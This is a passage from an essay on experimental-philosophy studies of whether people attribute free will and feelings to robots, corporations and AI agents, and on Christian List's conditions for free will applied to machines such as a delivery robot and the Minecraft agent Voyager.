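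This is the best evidence here that the kind of body affects judgments of free will even when behaviour stays the same. However, it doesn't support the direct embodiment claim over the mental-state claim, because the students also rated the robots lower on sensation, reasoning and understanding other people, with the widest gap on basic emotions such as fear and sadness. Perhaps they called the robots less free because they believed the robots felt and thought less. To test the direct claim, researchers would have to check whether people who credit a human and a robot with the same mental states still call the robot less free.

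Nahmias and colleagues found that, among the students who read about robots, those who said the robots had conscious experiences attributed more free will to them. But the students sorted themselves into these groups, as the researchers acknowledge, and a student who is generous towards robots may credit them with consciousness, free will and everything else on the list.

The study also tested the role of programming. Half of the stories about robots said that the robots could learn from experience, for instance by picking up new languages from people who spoke them. The other half said that the robots came with all the information they would ever need. This difference had no detectable effect on any rating, even though freedom from other people's control had been one of the best predictors in Monroe's experiment. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that the students may have found the information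 unimportant, or that they already thought of robots as programmed and a few sentences could not change their minds.

The result counts against the idea that learning makes a robot seem free, but it does not show whether people care where a robot's goals came from. A robot that learns French from its neighbours may still have got all its goals from its makers, so a student who objects to installed goals would have no reason to treat it as more free than a robot that arrived speaking French.

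### Feelings or deliberation

In their second study, Nahmias and colleagues told students whether the robots in the story were conscious, and collected 278 usable sets of answers. One version of the story said the robots actually felt pain, saw colours and experienced emotions. The other said they processed information and behaved in the same ways as humans, but only appeared to feel and see.

The students rated the conscious robots as slightly more free, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (F(1, 274) = 3.89, p = .05). They did not hold the conscious robots any more responsible, which fits poorly with the view that free will is the control that responsibility requires. Whether the robots learned or came preprogrammed again made no difference.

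Shepherd found a far larger effect. In his experiment, whether the machine was conscious accounted for about 34% of the variation in free-will ratings that other factors did not explain, compared with about 1.4% in the study by Nahmias and colleagues. Differences between the studies could explain this, as Shepherd recruited people online and asked about a single act, while Nahmias and colleagues asked students about robots in general. But the descriptions of the machines may also matter. Shepherd described his nonconscious machine as not consciously deliberating, whereas Nahmias and colleagues didn't mention deliberation in their description, and their students rated nonconscious robots just as highly on reasoning and reflection as conscious ones. Much of Shepherd's effect may therefore have come from the machine's lack of deliberation rather than its lack of feelings.

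Nahmias and colleagues favour a different explanation. They think that an agent is free only if things can matter to it, and that nothing can matter to an agent without feelings. They looked for signs that students reason this way with a mediation analysis, which checks whether one factor affects another through a third. If calling a robot conscious makes students think it is free by making them think it has emotions, then the description's effect on their judgments of freedom should vanish once the analysis controls for the emotions each student attributed to the robot.

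The difference did nearly vanish, falling from 0.31 points to about 0.003. Students who thought the robots could feel emotions attributed more free will to them, especially if those emotions involved how people treat each other, such as guilt and pride. Once emotions were in the analysis, attributing sensations to the robots, such as really hearing music or smelling food, made no detectable difference. Yet the description had changed what students thought about sensations more than what they thought about emotions.

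Emotions may well matter to people for the reason Nahmias and colleagues give, but their analysis does not establish this. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions of consciousness but could not assign the students' beliefs about emotions. The same pattern would appear if students first decided that a robot was free and then inferred that it could feel guilt. The scale for guilt and similar emotions also included questions about whether the robots cared about what happened to themselves and others, so it measured more than emotion.

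The data do not establish their conclusion that people consider emotions more than the capacity to reason. The mediation analysis left out reasoning because the description of consciousness had not changed students' views of the robot's ability to reason. Without variation in that apparent ability, the experiment could not show how much it matters. In Monroe's experiments, where the characters differed in their capacity to choose, that capacity predicted judgments of free will better than any other factor the university reports.

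When people tie free will to consciousness, they may not be thinking of felt experience. The dictionary definitions of "conscious" that Sytsma and Snater collected in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”* include being aware of what one is doing and being deliberate or intentional. Someone who reads that a robot is not conscious may conclude that it acts like a sleepwalker. She would then call it unfree because it doesn't know what it is doing, whether or not she thinks it experiences colours and pain.

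One of Sytsma and Snater's own stories describes an exact physical duplicate of the reader, so the two have the same kind of body. If a reader judges that a duplicate without felt experience is less free than she is, she can't be reacting to a metal body, though she might be reacting to the fact that it is a copy. If she judges it equally free, she doesn't require felt experience for free will.

Participants in Nahmias's second study also seem to have had trouble with subtle distinctions about consciousness. In one version of the story, which the researchers left out of their main analysis, the robots had conscious experiences that played no part in causing their actions. Students responded to these robots much as they did to the ordinary conscious robots. The researchers suspect that the students did not understand the idea, which is a reason for caution about any experiment that tries to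 explain a philosophical notion of consciousness in a few lines.

### Living aliens and written stories

In Nahmias's two studies, the researchers changed what the robots could learn or feel, but never their bodies or what they were made of. The participants were about 20 years old on average, and around 70% of those recruited were women. The results may not hold for older people or for people outside American universities.

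A living alien would help to separate being alive from being human. Like the robot, it has an unfamiliar body that is clearly not human inside, but like the human, it is alive and nobody built it. Nahmias (2019), in *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?*, mentions scenarios in which humanoid robots or aliens either have or lack conscious sensations, conscious emotions, and language and intelligence.

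In a draft of their chapter, Nahmias and colleagues remark that most people seem to picture aliens, and many animals, as both conscious and free. This is weak evidence, because they removed the remark from the published version, which describes the alien studies only as ongoing. Even if the remark is correct, people might attribute free will to aliens because aliens are alive, are assumed to have feelings, or have no programmers. To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether people would still attribute more free will to an alien than to a robot with the same feelings and the same independence.

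The alien's appearance could also matter. *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?* reports that humanoid features make people more likely to think an alien feels pain.

All these experiments relied on written descriptions, which invite people to reason deliberately about an agent. Edouard Machery and colleagues have proposed that people also *perceive* free will, much as they see moving shapes on a screen as alive. If they are right, a person who watched the robot hesitate, glance around and slip the wallet into its pocket might see it as acting freely before she considered what it was made of. She might then reject that impression when she remembered that it was a robot. Written stories measure only the considered judgment, which could differ from the impression people form in a real encounter.

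Shepherd, Monroe and Nahmias also ran these studies before fluent chatbots were widely used. Their participants knew robots mainly from films and had to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation. People who now talk to chatbots every day may find it easier to believe that a machine can deliberate, or they may have concluded that a machine can talk about making choices without making them.

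## Whether the kind of body changes the mind people see in it

The students who rated robots as less free than humans also thought that the robots felt less. A robot's body might lead people to think that it feels little or nothing, and that belief might then lead them to deny that it is free. The mediation analysis by Nahmias and colleagues addressed the second step. The first step needs a separate test, since people might deny feelings to robots for reasons unrelated to their bodies.

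Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, call a general version of the first step the "discontinuity view". On this view, people refuse to attribute feelings to anything without the right kind of body, but may attribute thoughts to things with no living body, such as corporations, robots and disembodied souls. For example, people could think a robot able to plan the theft of a wallet but unable to feel guilty about it.

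### Corporations that think but don't feel

A corporation has goals and acts on information, but it has no flesh, face or limbs. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about the fictional Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that sentences about what Acme believed, intended, wanted, knew or had decided averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences about experiences, such as Acme feeling excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. The same pattern later appeared in Hong Kong, though the difference between groups and individuals was smaller there than among Americans.

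Knobe and Prinz then tested whether the word "feeling" changed people's ratings. People gave 6.1 to the sentence that Acme regrets its recent decision but only 2.8 to the sentence that it is feeling regret. The sentences about being upset got 5.3 without "feeling" and 1.9 with it. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think a corporation can regret something but can't feel the regret. However, the sentences without "feeling" also mentioned what Acme regretted or was upset about, which may have made them sound more natural. Sytsma and Machery found no significant difference between the ratings for "Microsoft is depressed" and "Microsoft is feeling depressed".

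Knobe (2011), in *Finding the Mind in the Body*, doubts that people are speaking loosely when they say that a corporation intends something, because sentences about a corporation's intentions activate the same brain regions as thinking about other people's minds. People also attribute mental abilities to God, another being without a body. In a study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, described in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, people said that God could think, remember and plan, but not feel pleasure, pain or fear. Many religious believers also think that God acts freely. If they agree that God lacks these feelings, they don't require them for free will, at least in God's case.

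Intuitive dualism may explain why belief seems to need a body less than pain does. Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, suggests that people intuitively think of the mind as separate from the body, and of knowledge and belief as the least bodily part of the mind. In earlier studies, people expected knowledge and beliefs to be more likely than other traits to survive death and less likely to show up in a brain scan. Seeing may seem more bodily because people associate it with the eyes.

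Berent starts from the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Most people feel that seeing colour would transform her. In five experiments, Berent asked people whether various experiences would be transformative and whether they would show up in the brain. An experience seemed transformative to people only when it seemed anchored in the human body. This fits the discontinuity view, but it doesn't show that people think experience needs a *living* body. Berent counts the brain as part of the body, and a person can think that seeing colour changes Mary's brain without having a view on whether a robot could see colour.

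### Can a corporation act happy?

Sytsma and Machery object that a corporation differs from a person in what it can do as well as in what it is made of. A corporation can't smile or laugh, so people may find the idea of a joyful one odd simply because they can't imagine how it would behave. In their own study, 22 University of Pittsburgh students rated sentences about Acme's actions. They gave 6.7 to the sentence saying it was building a new factory and 1.2 to the one saying it was eating a burrito with hot sauce. The gap in ratings between things a company can do and things only an individual can do was about as large as the gap between thoughts and feelings when another 51 people rated Knobe and Prinz's original sentences.

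Knobe and Prinz argued that a corporation could have a state that works much like depression. When Microsoft's cash runs low, for instance, its departments might stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Sytsma and Machery reply that readers are unlikely to picture Acme this way, and that even if they did, the company still wouldn't show depression as a person does. The reply seems right to me about this experiment, which can't separate the lack of a body from the lack of bodily behaviour.

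Knobe and Prinz's enchanted chair avoids this problem. A sorceress has given the chair a mind, and it thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when people carry them out badly. When Knobe and Prinz asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, the average answer was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A chair has neither flesh nor a human shape, so people don't strictly require either one to attribute feelings. But the story says that magic gave the chair a mind, and readers may have assumed that the spell gave it feelings too. They have no such reason to attribute feelings to a factory-made robot.

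### Human and robot bodies with different brains

The philosopher Bryce Huebner varied an agent's body and brain separately while keeping its behaviour the same. He described a human or a robot, controlled by either a human brain or a computer processor, and asked people how strongly they agreed that it had certain mental states. Knobe explains that the robot behaved exactly like a human on every psychological test. About 95 people were asked about belief and pain, and about 110 others about belief and happiness. The table compares each altered agent with an ordinary human.

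| | Has beliefs | Feels pain | Feels happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human body, computer processor** | No clear difference | Less agreement | Less agreement |
| **Robot body, human brain** | No clear difference | Less agreement | No clear difference |
| **Robot body, computer processor** | No clear difference | Less agreement | Less agreement |

Slightly more people agreed than disagreed that the mixed agents felt pain. Of the 25 who read about a human body with a processor, 11 agreed that it felt pain and 8 disagreed. Of the 23 who read about a robot body with a human brain, 9 agreed and 7 disagreed. The rest were neutral.

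The brain seems to matter more than the rest of the body when people judge whether something can feel happiness, because replacing the brain with a processor lowered agreement, while replacing the body did not detectably lower it. Monroe similarly found that people overwhelmingly attributed free will to a human brain in a mechanical body. Pain is different, perhaps because people associate it with skin and flesh as well as the brain.

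Scientific American draws a stronger conclusion, that people are more likely to attribute feelings to something with a human-looking body whether a brain or a processor controls it. Huebner's statistics support this only for pain, when both agents have brains. He found no significant difference between the human body and the robot body when both had processors. But only around 25 people judged each agent, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

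The contrast between feelings and beliefs is also less certain than it looks. Huebner found that people's judgments about pain and happiness differed between the agents, and found no difference for belief. But the test of whether feelings and beliefs followed different patterns was not significant in either experiment (p = .13 for pain, p = .16 for happiness). The type of agent may have affected both, but belief less strongly.

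### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

All of these studies assume that people have a concept of felt experience that covers pain, joy and seeing colours. Sytsma and Machery doubt that they do. In a later study, which Sytsma describes in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, they told people about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Jimmy could pick out a box of the right colour and move it as instructed. People tended to say that Jimmy saw red but to deny that he felt pain or anger, although philosophers usually treat seeing red and feeling pain as equally clear examples of felt experience.

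Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people said "saw" only because they had no other way to report that the robot had registered the colour. They offered a list that included "detected green" and "identified the green box" and let people choose every statement that seemed right. Only 7 of 25 people now said that the robot, Jimmy, saw green, while 16 of 28 said that Timmy, a human undergraduate who did the same task, saw it. But only half said that Timmy had *detected* green, which he obviously had, so the list probably lowered the numbers. When Sytsma repeated the study with 90 people, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue and 67.5% said that Timmy did. In another version with 100 people, slightly more than half said that Jimmy saw "the blue box".

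McLaughlin and Rose offer another reply in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, which is that an animal or machine can see without having visual experiences. Butterflies can tell colours apart under changing light, for example, but McLaughlin and Rose doubt that there is anything it is like to be a butterfly. People who say that Jimmy sees red may mean only that he can tell red from other colours. If so, they could still have the philosophers' concept and think that it doesn't apply to him.

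The dispute matters less for free will than it may seem, because Nahmias and colleagues link freedom to emotion and to things mattering to an agent, not to seeing colours. People deny that Jimmy feels pain or anger, so the two-step explanation still stands even if they have no general concept of felt experience.

When Sytsma asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or not biological. This is the most direct evidence that material matters to them. However, people don't always know why they make a judgment, and they may have been repeating what they had heard about robots. Fiala, Arico and Nichols call it a platitude in our culture that robots can't feel pain or emotion. They also argue that a face, interactive behaviour or certain kinds of movement quickly incline people to attribute all sorts of mental states, and that slower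 reflection may then overrule this first reaction. If so, people's answers to a questionnaire could reflect the platitude instead of their first reaction.

### Looking at the body

A 2011 study by Kurt Gray, Knobe, Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Lisa Feldman Barrett suggests that drawing attention to someone's body does not make that person seem more free. It should do so if having a body makes people seem more free by making them seem more able to feel. The researchers used a photography book that showed each model both clothed and naked, in the same position and with the same facial expression. They randomly assigned each participant to see a clothed or a naked model and asked how capable the model was, compared with the average person, of things like self-control, planning, feeling fear and feeling pleasure.

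Participants thought the naked models were more capable of fear and pleasure but less capable of planning and self-control. Knobe thinks participants saw the models more as animals, with more of the capacities people associate with animals and fewer of those they consider distinctively human. He rejects the idea that participants saw the models as mere objects, since objects don't feel anything. Gray has also drawn attention to people's bodies in other ways, even by mentioning their blood type, and found each time that others attributed more feelings to them.

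The study is evidence against any simple link between bodies and free will. Self-control and planning are close to the capacity for choice that best predicted judgments of free will in Monroe's experiments, and people attributed less of both when they attended to the body. A body might therefore make someone seem more free in one way and less free in another. The researchers did not ask about free will in the questions Knobe describes, so the net effect is unknown.

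The study also doesn't show what would happen if the agent had a different kind of body. Everyone in the photographs was plainly human, clothed or not, so the photographs varied how much of the body people saw but not what it was made of. Knobe doesn't say how large the effects were.

### Where a being started out

People may care less about what a body is made of now than about whether it started out human or robotic. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2020), in *The Eternal Robot*, asked 481 people to imagine either a human turning into a robot or a robot turning into a human. The change took 20 steps, each replacing a part or ability, such as the legs, the heart or logical thinking, with one that worked equally well. After every step, participants rated from 0 to 100% how much humanness and how much of the original self remained.

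Even after the last step, people did not see the former robot as completely human or the former human as completely robotic. A former human with only robotic parts has the same sort of body as an ordinary robot, so material can't explain why people judged the two differently. When participants explained why the robot had not become human, they often said that it was made unnaturally or that an individual remains what it originally was, however many parts it exchanges.

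After the same exchange of parts, people judged that the former human kept less of its humanness and self than the former robot kept of its robotness and self. Sticking to the starting category doesn't explain this difference, because it should affect both cases equally. People seem to think that a being can easily lose its humanness and that a machine can hardly gain it.

Ullrich and colleagues did not ask whether the agents could feel or had free will, and some of the replacements, such as those for emotions, concerned the mind rather than the body. But the experiment suggests that some of the apparent resistance to metal bodies is resistance to anything that began as a machine. *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* (Reuter, 2022) mentions other research claiming that people do not think a duplicated hamster has conscious experiences. If that is right, even a body just like the original's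 may not be enough for people to think an animal is conscious.

### Appearance and behaviour

Ullrich and colleagues describe two studies of how a robot's appearance affects the mind people see in it. Xu and Sar found that people attributed more experience and agency to machines that resembled humans than to other machines, though less than to humans. Martini and colleagues showed people images of robots ranging from mechanical to humanlike and found that a more human appearance made no difference until it passed a certain threshold. So looks can affect how much mind people see in a machine, but a small change, such as adding eyes to a vacuum cleaner, might do very little.

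Behaviour can affect the mind people see in a robot even when the robot does not look human. In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos of robots that did not look human. In each of five experiments, one robot displayed a behavioural cue that the other did not: affecting its surroundings, reaching a goal by different means, acting efficiently, learning from the past or adjusting to the context.

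Each cue on its own made people attribute more selfhood to the robot. Pohl and colleagues use "selfhood" as an umbrella term for agency, experience, intelligence and similar qualities, which they measured with questionnaires. A single cue also made people credit the robot with most of the other qualities. A robot that finds a second route to its goal may therefore seem more able to feel, even though its flexibility is not evidence that it can.

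Learning had no detectable effect in the stories by Nahmias and colleagues, but it did in these videos. People who saw the videos watched the robot behave differently, whereas the students only read that a robot could learn, and watching may affect people more. Selfhood is also a much looser notion than free will. Either difference could explain why the results differ, and an experiment that showed the same videos but asked about free will could help decide between them.

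People can disagree about a robot's mind even when its body stays the same. Koban and Banks (2024), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which 967 people watched or interacted with the same humanoid robot. Those who thought it more able to feel emotions were moderately more likely to say that it had a mind. Its perceived ability to do things such as tell right from wrong did not significantly predict their answers. This is a correlation, and people may have inferred that the robot had feelings because they had already decided that it had a mind. The finding is also about having a mind, and people could well give more weight to telling right from wrong when they judge free will.

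### Do people believe in the minds they attribute?

Someone who says a triangle on a screen is chasing a circle usually doesn't believe the triangle wants anything. Researchers have often argued that people talk about robots in the same way, attributing beliefs and desires to them without thinking these are real. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke claim that people tend to explain and predict robots' behavior in terms of mental states without reflecting on whether those states exist.

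Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, argues instead that attributing a mental state to a robot can't easily be separated from having beliefs about whether the state is real, and that researchers should find out which beliefs people have. A customer who says that the robot in the coffee shop wanted the wallet may think that it really had a desire. She may also mean that something non-mental, such as its program, makes the statement true, or that it is true only within a kind of story. Datteri distinguishes all three views from talking about desires only to predict what the robot will do, because a person can accept an assumption for that purpose without believing it.

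Whether people mean these descriptions literally matters for blame. A customer has some reason to ask whether the robot deserves blame if they think it really wanted the wallet, but not if they are only predicting its next move. The distinction also affects how to interpret Huebner's result that people attribute beliefs to humans and robots alike. People rating a robot could agree that it believes something as strongly as people rating a human, but mean it less literally. Arico and colleagues found that people tended to treat thoughts attributed to groups as literally true, which suggests that they aren't always speaking loosely. But if people speak more loosely about robots than about humans, equal ratings could hide a difference that the body makes.

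## Free will as choice and control, whatever the body

Customers in the coffee shop might wrongly deny that the robot is free. Whether it could be free depends on what free will requires. List proposes three conditions, none of which involves flesh, life or a physical shape. If his conditions are right, the mental-state claim is true, because the body matters only through what it allows a being to think, choose and do.

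### Three conditions for free will

According to List, an entity has free will if and only if it meets all three conditions, perhaps after some fine-tuning.

- *Intentional agency:* it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities:* it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- *Causal control:* its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

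The woman who pockets the wallet meets these conditions. She wants the money and believes nobody is watching, she could leave the wallet where it is, and she takes it because she intends to. In List's view, someone who acts out of compulsion fails at least one of these conditions, although her body may be just like anyone else's.

List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved or a ranking of such states. These definitions don't exclude an internal state merely because it is electronic, though some philosophers deny that anything inside a machine can be about the world.

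These conditions are weaker than those for responsibility. List finds it plausible that great apes meet them, but he thinks non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought, so an ape could have free will without being blameworthy. People who use "free will" to mean all the control that blame requires would need to add conditions, perhaps including an ability to recognise moral reasons. That ability is also mental, so adding it would be consistent with the mental-state claim.

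### Explanation as evidence

Nobody can see a goal by opening up a machine, so List relies on what Dennett called the intentional stance. We take this stance when we assume that something has beliefs and desires and predict that it will act sensibly given them. We take the physical stance when we use its parts and the laws of nature to predict what it will do. List's friends know that he dislikes alcohol, for example, so they can predict what he will order in a restaurant without knowing anything about his neurons.

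Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that the intentional stance predicts usefully and in enough detail. List worries that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system really has the capacities they mention, just as the success of gravitational explanations is evidence that gravity exists. On his view, the evidence could mislead us, and there could be agents whose behaviour nobody has yet explained.

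It is less clear how much evidence is enough. In a draft from late 2024, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. In the later version, he asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it that way, a test that more machines could pass.

List also disagrees with Dennett about whether acting freely requires being able to do otherwise. Dennett held in some of his writings that it does not. His example was Martin Luther, who refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church and reportedly said that he could do nothing else. List replies that Luther could have withdrawn it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

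List's main argument for requiring alternatives is that we can't explain what people do by their goals without assuming that they have alternatives. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for a party assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them against her goals, and picked one for that reason. The last two assumptions make no sense without the first. List thinks that if explaining a machine's behaviour requires the same assumptions, we have the same kind of reason to say that the machine has alternatives.

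### A robot that saves its battery

List makes the third condition precise with two counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if both are true:

1. If the agent did not have that mental state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that mental state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

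Suppose List raises his arm in a committee meeting because he intends to vote yes. Without the intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would have raised his arm even if he had sat in a different chair, so the intention is a difference-making cause. The exact pattern of firing in his neurons is not, because his arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired differently while his intention stayed the same.

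The same test works for a machine. For example, a delivery robot might have to drop off a parcel and return to its depot with at least 10% of its battery left. It starts with 40%. The short route goes over a hill and would use 35%, while the longer, flat route would use 25%. The robot prefers faster routes but rejects any that would break the battery limit, so it takes the flat route and gets back with 15%.

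The robot has a goal, an estimate of its charge and a map with two usable routes, so it seems to meet the first two conditions. To test the third, suppose the robot had estimated its charge at 80%. It would have gone over the hill, because it would have expected to return with 45%. If it had made the same estimate of 40% on a slightly windier day, it would still have taken the flat route. Given the robot's goal, both counterfactuals are true of its estimate.

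The robot's choice depends on its estimate of the battery's charge, not on the charge itself. If the battery held 80% but a faulty gauge showed 40%, the robot would still go round the hill. But if roadworks had closed the hill, the robot would have taken the flat route whatever it estimated, so its estimate would not have been the difference-making cause.

### The same controller in a simulation

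Suppose an engineer copies the robot's control system into a simulated vehicle that drives through a simulated town on a simulated battery, whose numbers match the real battery's.

| | Delivery robot | Simulated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional agency** | A goal and an estimate of a real battery's charge guide the choice | The same goal and estimate guide it, but the battery is simulated |
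| **Alternative possibilities** | Two real routes | Two simulated routes |
| **Causal control** | The estimate decides where the robot goes | The estimate decides where the simulated vehicle goes |

Each condition now concerns simulated things, but the vehicle meets all three if the robot did. It can't deliver a real parcel, but that doesn't show that it lacks control over what it does.

If the engineer also disconnected the controller from the vehicle, the controller would still estimate the charge and select the flat route, but the vehicle would not move, so the second counterfactual would be false. The controller would then resemble the man in Monroe's experiment whose thoughts could not control his actions. It might still control its own decisions, since Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, counts deciding to do something as a mental action. For any other kind of action, List's conditions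 require the agent to be connected to something it can affect. This connection is embodiment only in the very weak sense of coupling, which a chatbot with software tools also has.

Software agents already act without robot bodies. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton describe AI agents that can take a coding or design task from an engineer, form and evaluate plans and sub-goals, and act to carry them out.

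List argues that a laptop running the right program wouldn't itself have free will, because free will belongs to the whole choice-making system that the laptop implements. This is a reply to the objection that it may sound odd for a laptop to acquire free will by running a program. Similarly, when a woman takes a wallet, we say that she chose to take it, not that her brain did.

List thinks corporations arguably meet the conditions too. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its goals and options, and the philosopher Kendy Hess argues that corporations act freely and are responsible for what they do. A corporation depends on its employees' bodies but has no body of its own, so anyone who thinks the corporation itself could act freely has a reason to doubt that free will requires a living body.

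### Voyager and Spitenik

The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some AI agents already meet List's conditions. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* includes the abstract of his paper. The paper's two examples are Voyager, an agent that uses a large language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes Spitenik as having the cognitive function of today's unmanned aircraft.

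*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that builds its own series of tasks as it explores the world of Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players collect materials and make things. The agent uses feedback from the game, error messages and its own checks on whether a task succeeded. Its designers still supplied the overall goal, which *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) quotes as "discovering as many diverse things as possible".

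Martela argues that the only viable way to explain what Voyager and Spitenik do is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. If Voyager makes a pickaxe before it looks for stone, we can explain this by saying that it is trying to get stone and needs the pickaxe. Listing every calculation inside the language model would take far longer and would not make that reason any clearer. Having a body evidently makes no difference to Martela's argument, since he reaches the same verdict about Spitenik, a physical drone, and Voyager, which acts only inside a game.

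Spitenik is weaker evidence than Voyager because it is hypothetical. It can show what List's conditions imply about such a drone, but not that any real drone meets them.

Martela says these agents have "functional free will", which an observer can judge from the outside. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says that something has it if we can understand its behaviour only by assuming that it makes free choices. He contrasts this with physical free will, in which an agent's intentions alter physical causal chains. He does not claim that his examples have physical free will or that they are conscious.

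List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but rejects the split between functional and physical free will. He worries that it makes functional free will look like a lesser kind, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, never at the level of physics. List seems right about this. If physical free will means that intentions break the laws of physics, humans presumably lack it too. If it only means that intentions affect physical events, the delivery robot's estimate already has such an effect when it influences which way the wheels turn. Neither meaning gives humans an advantage over machines.

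Martela is more cautious about responsibility. He says that when a dog attacks a child, we can blame the dog and train it, but its owner is still responsible. Likewise, he says we can blame an AI drone, but its developer carries the main responsibility.

### Whether this makes agency too cheap

If anything we can explain by its goals is an agent, agents are everywhere. Even a thermostat would count, since we can say it turns on the heating because it "believes" the room is colder than it "wants". *Free Will and Physics* applies one model of decision-making to a person buying something, a drone avoiding obstacles and a phone saving its battery. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier proposes that AI researchers use "agent" more narrowly, for systems that can have things "up to" them.

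List replies that we should attribute free will to a system only when viewing it as a choice-making agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives do. A chess computer seems to choose the best move, but a fixed rule that leads from each board position to the next explains its play equally well without mentioning choice. List would therefore not credit it with free will, and he says the same about thermostats.

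By this standard, the delivery robot probably isn't free either. A single rule describes its behaviour: take the hill if the predicted charge on return is at least 10%, and otherwise take the flat route. The two counterfactuals are true of the robot, but similar ones are true of a thermostat, so they aren't enough to show that something is free. A stronger candidate for free will would have to deal with so many goals and surprises that no simple rule could replace an explanation of its behaviour in terms of choice.

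The weakness in List's reply is that the need for an explanation seems to depend on who is explaining. A being with unlimited memory might predict the woman from her neurons as easily as we predict a thermostat, but her freedom can't depend on whether such a being exists. List could answer that this being would still miss an important pattern: whichever neurons were involved, she would have left the wallet alone if she had not wanted the money. But the thermostat shows a similar pattern. List would probably do better to rely on his view that agency and free will come in degrees, which lets him say that a thermostat has at most a trivial amount of either.

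*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) offers a test that depends less on who is explaining the behaviour. A system has "functional agency" only if, among other things, it changes its behaviour when its actions start to have different results. A thermostat fails this test. The delivery robot would meet this requirement if it noticed that its worn motors were using more power on the hill and updated its map. However, functional agency concerns how a system reaches a goal and does not require the system to have set it.

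*The Embodied Hijack* raises a worry about the body, pointing out that the intentional stance works only if the underlying system is stable, and that organisms are stable because their bodies continually maintain themselves. Chatbots are a good test case because they can give inconsistent answers to different users. If a chatbot says it wants one thing in the morning and the opposite in the afternoon, attributing a lasting desire to it won't help anyone predict what it does next.

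But List's test requires a system to be stable, whatever it is made of, so a stable system that isn't alive may pass. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* makes a case for treating language models as minimal agents with beliefs and desires. It notes that we often attribute such states to people because of long-term patterns in their behaviour, as when we say that a colleague who keeps buying lottery tickets wants to win. Researchers can check whether a machine shows such patterns. If only living systems turned out to be stable enough, this would support the indirect embodiment claim, since the body would matter by making lasting beliefs and desires possible.

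*Interrogating artificial agency* discusses the objection that machines can't be agents, because agents act for reasons and only something with understanding can have reasons. One possible reply is that some primitive actions don't require reasons. A robot vacuum cleaner might then still count as an agent, but this doesn't help List much, because his first condition requires beliefs and desires.

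### Whether a deterministic program leaves any choice

A computer program that follows a deterministic algorithm can do only one thing next, given its exact state. *Free will as structured unpredictability* explains that, for incompatibilists, such a program therefore has no genuine alternatives. List can't just reply that free will doesn't require alternatives, because he makes them one of his conditions for it.

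He replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. The physical level includes every detail, such as the state of each circuit or neuron. The agential level includes only facts such as what the agent believes and which options it is considering. Many physical states can correspond to the same agential state.

Suppose the woman sees the wallet, wants the money, worries about getting caught and hasn't yet decided. Call this agential state *S*. Her brain could be in many physical states while she is in *S*. If physics is deterministic, one of them, *s*₁, might lead only to her taking the wallet, and another, *s*₂, only to her leaving it. Leaving it is therefore physically impossible given *s*₁. But *S* is compatible with both physical states, so either action can follow from it. List calls this kind of possibility agential, and he thinks it is the kind free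 will requires.

A critic could object that this just ignores information about her brain. A tossed coin can also land either way if we ignore its exact speed and spin, and nobody thinks the coin has a choice. List can reply that the coin is not an agent, because treating it as one doesn't help explain how it lands. On his account, alternatives at a higher level matter for free will only if the best explanation at that level describes an agent choosing between them.

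The delivery robot raises a harder problem. If we include its estimate, its goal and its rule for choosing routes in its agential state, only the flat route can follow, even at the agential level. List's remarks about Luther suggest an answer. Luther's values explained why he stood firm, but they did not make it impossible for him to give in. Similarly, the robot's rule explains why it takes the flat route, but does not remove the hill from its options. The robot could go over the hill in the sense that it would if it ranked the routes differently.

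This answer will satisfy many compatibilists, but not people who think a choice is free only if it remains open given all the agent's beliefs and values. By that standard, the woman may not be free either, since her beliefs and values may fully determine what she does.

In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) builds unpredictability into the machine. By his definition, an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another one at random. His example is an agent that drives when it rains, cycles when the sky is grey and walks when the weather is nice. On a sunny day it chooses to walk, but a switch may then trigger a random choice among walking, cycling, driving and staying put.

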